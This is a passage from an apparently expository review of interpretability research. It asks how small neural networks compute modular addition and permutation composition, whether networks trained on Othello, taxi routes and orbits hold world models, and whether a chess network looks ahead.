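Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They used the numbers from 0 to 58. Some of their networks were ordinary transformers, whose attention heads can multiply one signal by another, as the trigonometric identities require. In others, they fixed the attention so that it could only add the representations of the two numbers. A typical network of each type arranged the numbers in circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the one with fixed attention did not add angles.

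Instead, it averaged the two positions. On a clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half their sum. In general, the midpoint of the two positions has the coordinates

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a + b)/2) × cos(w(a − b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = sin(w(a + b)/2) × cos(w(a − b)/2)

The first factor in each line gives the direction, which depends on the sum, and the second gives the distance from the centre, which depends on the difference. The table shows five pairs of hours that add up to 8 o'clock.

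| Hours | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 4 o'clock | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 4 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | none | 0 |
| 12 + 8 | 10 o'clock | 0.5 |

To get the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling either 4 or 10 gives 8 o'clock, so both directions lead to the right answer. Neurons can approximate this step with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

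score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and each answer has its own pair of opposite slices. The score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, reaching zero when they are opposite. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so they don't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network resolves this by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

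The dependence on a − b lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart even when every answer is right. Zhong and colleagues took the scores that a network gave to correct answers and measured how much they varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much they varied across all pairs. A ratio near 0 means the score depends mostly on the difference, as it does in the pizza algorithm. They also compared the effects of small changes to the representations of the two numbers. These effects should be identical if the network adds the representations, but not if it multiplies them.

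| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Variation within the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing each number | 99.4% | 33.4% |

When the researchers left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Both algorithms can add every pair correctly, so an observer who thought this network used the clock could judge its competence correctly while mistaking its algorithm. The mistake would matter when predicting which sums would fail first if the network were damaged.

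Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. These switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms. The researchers think attention favours the clock because attention can multiply, while wider layers of neurons favour the pizza.

The two algorithms don't cover every network that learned the task. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' experiments met their strict standard for arranging the numbers in a circle, and in deeper ones the share was 12 per cent or less. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circular arrangement as a robust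 regularity across studies of modular addition. This variation makes it risky to infer the algorithm from the type of network, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) does when it assumes a trigonometric method because its transformer has attention.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

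In their account, each neuron responds to a group of sums that lie close together on its circle, and neurons on different circles together narrow down the answer. These groups only approximate those in the theorem, because the theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. The researchers predicted that a network needs few circles, and that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this in transformers and simpler networks. In many of these networks, they also replaced every neuron's input with a simple combination of waves without lowering accuracy.

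This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' results. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, so they are describing the network in less detail than Zhong and colleagues do. At that level of detail, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, although they combine two numbers through different steps.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the steps are nearly the same too. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock network and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a circle. In a clock, these inputs would form a ring, with every pair of numbers at the same distance from the centre, but they formed a filled disc, as in the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and the team concluded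 that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The paper's theorem assumes that each neuron receives the sum of one wave for a and another for b, which excludes the clock from the start, so the evidence has to come from the measurements. These show that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also receive a signal that depends directly on a + b, which requires some of the clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' second measure, the effects of changing each number, still separates the two types clearly on average, although it fails for some individual networks. Networks with ordinary attention thus seem to do a little of what the clock requires, while most of their computation resembles the pizza.

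The finding that networks represent numbers as points on circles has held up better than the account of how they combine those points. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities even in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the combining step in language models.

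### Combining two shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. A network receives two of these shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs. The other 8,640 are new combinations of familiar shuffles.

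*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. The network would look up the two matrices, multiply them and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices describe rotations, so the angle-adding method is a special case.

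Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product matrices from the network's neurons. When they removed the more important of its two sets of matrices, the network did worse than random guessing. For each of seven groups, they examined four networks of each of two types, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, though with different sets of matrices. They did not explain how the neurons multiply.

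In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts shuffles into a few classes, called cosets, and responds the same way to every shuffle in a class.

Consider a neuron that helps to decide whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle takes that card to some place, which we can call p. The second brings a card to place 1 from some place q. The card from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if p and q are the same. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron receives these inputs:

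| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, for p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, for q | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when p equals q. The neuron fires if their sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires if the sum is negative. If neither fires, the card has gone from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting place and destination, and their results identify the combined shuffle.

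Every network also had at least two neurons that tracked parity. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two cards at a time, and the number of swaps for a given shuffle is either always even or always odd. Two even shuffles or two odd ones combine to make an even shuffle, while one of each makes an odd shuffle.

### Proofs as tests of explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

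Their program first builds an idealized network that follows an explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's minimum lead over every other answer in that network, then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than the bound, the real network must also give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks it against the real weights.

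Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five cards. Testing every pair of shuffles took an average of 2.2 seconds per network and confirmed that all 100 were perfectly accurate. A proof based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. The matrix explanation didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because it didn't specify enough about what the neurons do.

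The team then proposed an explanation that combines the two. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges these points just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the neurons' inputs come from matrices. Stander and colleagues were also right that a neuron treats whole classes of shuffles alike, because when a neuron's input depends only on where one point goes, every shuffle that moves the point to the same place produces the same input. Neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together, and the new account proposes that the neurons collectively cover every pair of points.

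The new explanation also shows why networks learn one set of matrices much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The more common set moves 5 points, so it needs at least 25 neurons to cover every pair. The other moves at least 10 points, so it needs at least 100.

Proofs based on the new explanation took about 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, for instance, certain pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so without the proofs the researchers might have thought that they understood every network.

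A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset explanation describes something real about the neurons, yet its guarantee was zero, and Wu and colleagues concede that their assumptions in turning it into a proof may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. Interventions, in this case, could appear to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues had used a series of interventions to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that they knew the account could not describe.

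Theorists are also trying to predict what networks will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) derives the kind of patterns that Chughtai and colleagues found, which generalise the waves in modular addition. But its networks train on every pair and learn the directions and sizes of their weights in separate stages, so the proof doesn't directly cover networks that grok.

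### Following a long series of shuffles

Someone watching a shell game tracks the order of the shells by updating it after each move. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this for a long series of moves, because each update depends on the previous one and the network has only a fixed number of layers.

Liu and colleagues described a shortcut in 2022. Two neighbouring shuffles can be replaced by a single equivalent one without knowing the objects' order, so a network can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once. Eight shuffles become one in three rounds, and a thousand need only ten. The result is as exact as updating the order one shuffle at a time. But a network with only enough layers for ten rounds can't handle more than 1,024 shuffles this way, however well it does on shorter series.

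*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that language models trained on this task learn one of two procedures. One resembles the shortcut that Liu and colleagues described. The other first computes the parity of the whole series, which is easy because it depends only on whether the number of odd shuffles is even or odd, whatever their order. With five objects, parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible final orders. The model then combines shuffles in rounds to determine which of the remaining orders is correct.

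Both kinds of model learn the same task, so the task alone does not determine the procedure. A low score would not reveal it either. Suppose a series is too long for the combining step, but the parity step still works. A model that guesses among the 60 orders with the right parity will be correct 1.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 0.8 per cent from guessing among all 120. The wrong answers would be more informative, because all of them would have the right parity, compared with about half if the model guessed among all 120.

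### How the accounts changed

| Task | First attribution | Later attribution | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, fixed attention | Adding angles, as in similar networks | Averaging positions | Scores depend on a − b |
| Modular addition, ordinary attention | Adding angles | Mostly averaging positions, still in dispute | Inputs to the neurons form a disc, not a ring |
| Combining two shuffles | Multiplying matrices, then sorting into cosets | Moving a small set of points, which explains both observations | Proofs of accuracy for about half of 100 networks |
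| Following many shuffles | Updating after each move, the obvious guess | Combining shuffles in rounds, sometimes after a parity step | Analysis of the models' internal computations |

None of the first attributions in the table survived unchanged, but this doesn't mean that most attributions are wrong, because the cases weren't chosen at random. Researchers returned to them because the tasks were convenient or because they doubted an earlier account, and a study that confirms an earlier account attracts less attention. The table also covers only a few closely related tasks, although the teams trained hundreds of networks on them.

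The number of errors also depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. If the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues argue, Nanda and colleagues' account lacked detail but was not wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require a reliable record of which algorithm each network uses, and none exists even for these small networks. Wu and colleagues can explain only about half of their networks, and most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither the clock nor the pizza.

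## Do networks trained on games, routes and orbits hold a model of their world?

Most of the tasks in the previous section had a fixed question and a single answer. In a board game or a drive across a city, the situation changes with every move, and a network that predicts the next move may need to keep track of it. It could do so with a world model, an internal representation of the environment's states and the links between them that it uses to act or predict. Or it could instead rely on patterns in the list of moves, much as a bee without a cognitive map might steer by familiar views. Researchers have tried to determine which of these methods networks trained on Othello games, taxi routes and planetary orbits use, and in each case a later study changed or challenged the first conclusion.

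### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the rules or any sign that there was a board.

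After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. More flexible probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Flexible probes got about 26 per cent of squares wrong on an untrained network, which suggests that they were reading the board from the trained network rather than computing it themselves.

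To find out whether the network used the board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position. The average would have been 2.68 if the change had not affected the predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network could not have learned typical moves.

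The linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, whereas the probes for black and white never got above about 75 per cent. The network's format suits its task, since the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. It also made intervention simpler, because adding a single direction to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, and the predicted moves changed to match.

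An observer can easily miss a network's model of its world by looking for it in the format a person would use. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, the units that Sudoku's rules concern, were right every time. Probes for the digit in each cell were right at most 80 per cent of the time, so those probes alone would have suggested an imprecise model of the grid. When the researchers overwrote the row, column and box signals to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already there, its top prediction changed in 99 per cent of cases.

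### Many local rules for one board

The Othello experiments showed that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online research report from 2024, concludes that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One of these rules concerns four squares in a row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is a sensible guess, because a disc placed at the edge of the board has to trap at least one other disc, and the neighbouring ones are likely candidates. But the network also applies the rule when B4 or C4 still belongs to the other side. Its internal board is then wrong for a few layers, until other signals outweigh the mistake.

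Neurons in later layers detect the arrangements of discs that make a move legal. The report found neurons in three of the layers that detect about 75 per cent of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Removing these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the moves they support by an average of only 1.5 per cent, so the evidence that they matter is weaker than the evidence that the network's representation of the board does. The report does not rule out that the network learned a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

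The rules are consistent with the earlier finding because they describe how the network arrives at the board representation, while the earlier finding was that the network has and uses one. That board is right on more than 99 per cent of squares, so its content is not fragmented, even if the network assembles it from fragments. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) nonetheless cites the 2024 report as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

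The network may have too few layers to update the board after every move. As a reader of the 2024 report pointed out, that can take 60 steps in sequence, and the network has eight layers. Another reader argued that many local checks amount to an algorithm if one short description generates them all, a point that also arises in the dispute over arithmetic. In Othello, that description could be the same test for trapped discs applied to every square and direction, but the 2024 report includes no test of whether such a description exists.

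Later work has found more support for the claim that networks trained on Othello represent the board than for the claim that they follow rules a person could read. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They recovered the board layout from the models with up to 99 per cent accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar features. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out human-readable rules.

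Othello-GPT seems to use both its internal board and some shortcuts to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which its board is complete. Near the end, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. But altering the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions.

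### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Early studies of game-playing networks often treated legal moves as evidence of a world model, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how weak that evidence can be. In one game they describe, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions may allow the same next move and differ only many moves later in which moves are legal, so a tester has to compare long continuations.

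Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example had a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N, NE or W. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. The model trained on shortest routes gave the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

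They then ran two new tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the intersection or the destination differs, so some continuations should be acceptable after only one of the routes. A perfect model would score 1 on both tests.

| Training routes | Next move is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
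|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The percentages for legal moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. Both new scores depend on a cut-off, because a model gives every direction some probability and the tester must decide how high that probability has to be for the direction to count as accepted. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a different method, partly to avoid such cut-offs.

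Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could, but still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over others. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so they rejected the idea that the model had the right map and made occasional mistakes.

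Finally, the researchers forced detours on the taxis by replacing some of each model's moves with the legal move it rated least likely. When they replaced one move in ten, the shortest-route model produced valid journeys only 6 per cent of the time. The random-walk model was unaffected at that rate, but its success rate fell to 51 per cent when they replaced three moves in four. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the street map, and that their incoherent maps made them fragile.

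The same tests distinguished two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked similar on older measures. The version trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed at the first detour. Random play covers many more situations than expert play, just as random walks cover many more than shortest routes.

### A faithful map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted its overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in the model's internal space. On new rides, they correctly identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections on at least 90 per cent of visits to each.

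To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed the taxi's position inside the model by subtracting the direction for its real intersection and adding the direction for one that was a single move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used random intersections instead.

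To test whether the model also represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues trained probes to predict where each legal move would lead, then tested them at intersections left out of the probes' training. The probes predicted the correct next intersection 89.2 per cent of the time, on a test that included moves the taxi did not make. In another test, the researchers inserted the direction that represents an intersection into the model and gave the model a move. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most among 4,516 candidates.

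The model gives impossible route directions mainly because it loses track of its position on this map. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and most of the differences between them lie in just 244. These directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.67, so a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also registers as 67 for the neighbour. Noise has to add over 33 more to the neighbour's signal than to the true intersection's to make the neighbour look like the true position. If the true signal weakens to 50, a difference of 17 is enough.

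Many of these confusions do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a taxi that confuses two of them still makes a legal turn. The model can also recover, since it keeps a running estimate of its position, as an ant does in path integration. When the researchers erased the model's record of earlier positions on rides of about 30 moves, they could identify the current intersection only 15 per cent of the time, down from almost 100 per cent.

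The harmful confusions occur mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the journeys used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves long by the shortest route. Because the model imitates random walks, it wanders, and on these longer journeys it can still be far from its destination after 60 moves. In those situations the position signal is much weaker and the noise is high. Situations where the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 0.1 per cent of training and 5.4 per cent of the test, but 57 per cent of the failures.

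This also explains why the check with random errors was misleading. It ruled out isolated wrong turns on a correct map, but not the errors of a taxi that has lost its place and takes turns that suit another intersection.

The compression test was misleading too. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the model had correctly identified the intersection where both routes ended, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the model made mistakes during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can also mislead. Early in training, another model scored 0.40 although fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets, because a model can produce the same wrong continuations for both routes.

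If the position signal is the problem, strengthening it should help. The researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Original model | With position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Long journeys that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Journeys with detours that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

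The repair removes about two thirds of the failures on long journeys, which is strong evidence that the map was usable all along. It removes only about a quarter of the failures with detours and a third of the shortfall in compression, so a weak position signal may not fully explain those two problems. The repair also required the researchers to tell the model where it was.

The two teams disagree partly because they use different definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a model recovers a world if it can produce all the valid sequences and no others, which the random-walk model fails to do. Beckmann and colleagues look for an internal structure that matches the streets and that the model uses, and they find one in the same model. The mistake, a case of under-attribution, was to infer from incoherent routes that the model's internal map was incoherent.

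This correction covers only the random-walk model in the 2024 study. Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on compression. The taxi results don't show whether those language models also had a sound representation that they failed to use.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

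F = Gm₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Their test measures how a network generalizes from new examples. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a little extra training to calculate forces. The team gave it 1 per cent of the correct forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The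 same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

That comparison gave the other model an advantage. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on the planet does, so positions alone aren't enough to calculate the force. But this can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, and a network that had learned gravity should at least have predicted weaker forces farther from the sun.

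Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Similarly, when they trained Othello networks further to reproduce the whole board, the reproduced boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They inferred that the networks group positions by their legal moves instead of tracking the board. But a network can do both, since the taxi model groups intersections by their legal moves and still tells almost all of them apart.

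*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to learn the law of gravity to how it receives its data. Each coordinate is given as one of 7,000 tokens, whose representations are random and unrelated when training begins. The representations of two neighbouring positions are therefore no more similar at first than those of two positions at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn the layout of space from examples.

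This learning was incomplete in the network that Vafa and colleagues released. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover only 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates from the tokens' representations, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't measure distances accurately will have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layout may still exist in a form that linear probes miss, and the network's excellent predictions make that plausible.

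They next trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. This improved the predictions but did not by itself produce Newton's law. What the networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered 99.8 per cent of the variation in the shape and orientation of the ellipse, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. With two positions, they recovered about 90 per cent for the ellipse and 99.9 per cent for the force.

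The equations of motion suggest why. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions therefore needs something like the acceleration to predict the third. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. This also gives better long-range predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are many others. So the networks that represented force more accurately made worse predictions.

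These results mostly shift the question from whether a network holds a model of its world to which model it holds. An ellipse is also a model of a planet's motion, and a network can predict orbits without representing forces. An observer who expects to find Newton's law is looking for a physicist's idealized algorithm, which solves many problems the network was never given.

The evidence for the two kinds of network is still limited. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether the networks use the ellipse or the force. Their simulations had a single planet and a sun of fixed strength, and if that strength had varied, two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one. They found the ellipses in their new networks, so the finding doesn't show what the original network computes.

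### Map, position and goal

Saying that a network "has a world model" doesn't specify whether it holds an accurate map, can locate itself on the map, or can use the map to reach a goal. The taxi models show that a network can have some of these abilities without the others.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model has a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set the compass themselves, the taxi headed in the direction they chose, typically to within 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of the model's moves remained legal, so a test that counted only legal moves would have missed the change. But the model reached far fewer destinations. Its success rate on journeys of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94 to 23 per cent. On journeys of 3 to 6 moves it still succeeded 68 per cent of the time, presumably because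 a wandering taxi often comes across a nearby destination by chance.

The models trained on shortest routes have roughly the opposite combination. The next table compares them with the large random-walk model and a smaller one. The compass error is how far a taxi typically strays from a direction the researchers impose.

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Compass error | Long journeys that stay on the streets | Success with detours |
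|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The model that finds the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time can head towards its destination but, by these measures, has a poor map of the streets, so the 2024 conclusion about it largely stands. On a street grid, a legal turn towards the destination is often also a step along a shortest route, which may be why the model does so well until a detour takes it somewhere unfamiliar. Inferring from its excellent routes that it has a full street map would be over-attribution.

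The model does have some information about the taxi's position, however. A probe trained to identify the current intersection was right 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to change the taxi's position inside the model, it made the correct turn in only about 20 per cent of trials. This rose to about 35 per cent with the averaged directions they had used on the random-walk model.

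The two random-walk models have maps of similar quality, but the smaller one loses track of its location about a third as often and handles detours better. Map quality therefore can't explain the difference. Model size may not explain it either, because the smaller model went through the training data six times and the larger one only once.

The abilities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a model of the smaller kind and found that it learned what kind of intersection it was at before it learned which one. After 5,000 of its 300,000 training steps, it could give the complete set of legal moves for 99 per cent of intersections, and its compass was nearly as accurate as it would ever be. But the researchers could reliably identify only 40 per cent of intersections from its activity.

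*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a related two-stage process in very small transformers that predict random walks on a grid. An early stage represents the walker's position and the time elapsed, and a later stage converts these into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, predict the walks equally well but separate the two stages less clearly. Good predictions therefore don't require a distinct internal map that a researcher can identify.

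Reaching a distant goal doesn't require planning a complete route either. In Beckmann and colleagues' account, the random-walk model chooses each turn by combining the legal moves at its current intersection with the direction of the destination. Like a dog that always makes the move that brings it closer to the ball fastest, the model could do this without comparing whole routes, even though it has a map that would allow it to.

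## Do networks plan ahead or recognize patterns?

A programmer who wanted a computer to play chess well would write a search program that lists the possible moves, works out the replies to each, judges the resulting positions and chooses the move that leads to the best one. A neural network could also play well by recognizing patterns in the current position, much as the taxi model could choose each turn without comparing whole routes. An observer may therefore be wrong to assume that a network searches because it plays well.

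In pattern recognition, a network chooses an action directly from features of the present situation. In look-ahead, it represents possible later actions and uses them to choose the next one. Search also requires comparing several possible futures. We would expect each method to produce different activity inside the network.

| Method | Represents later moves | Altering them changes the next move | Compares alternatives |
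|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe that predicts later moves is not enough to show look-ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

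### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network receives one position and rates every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Even without the search program, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

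To find positions where look-ahead was most likely, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

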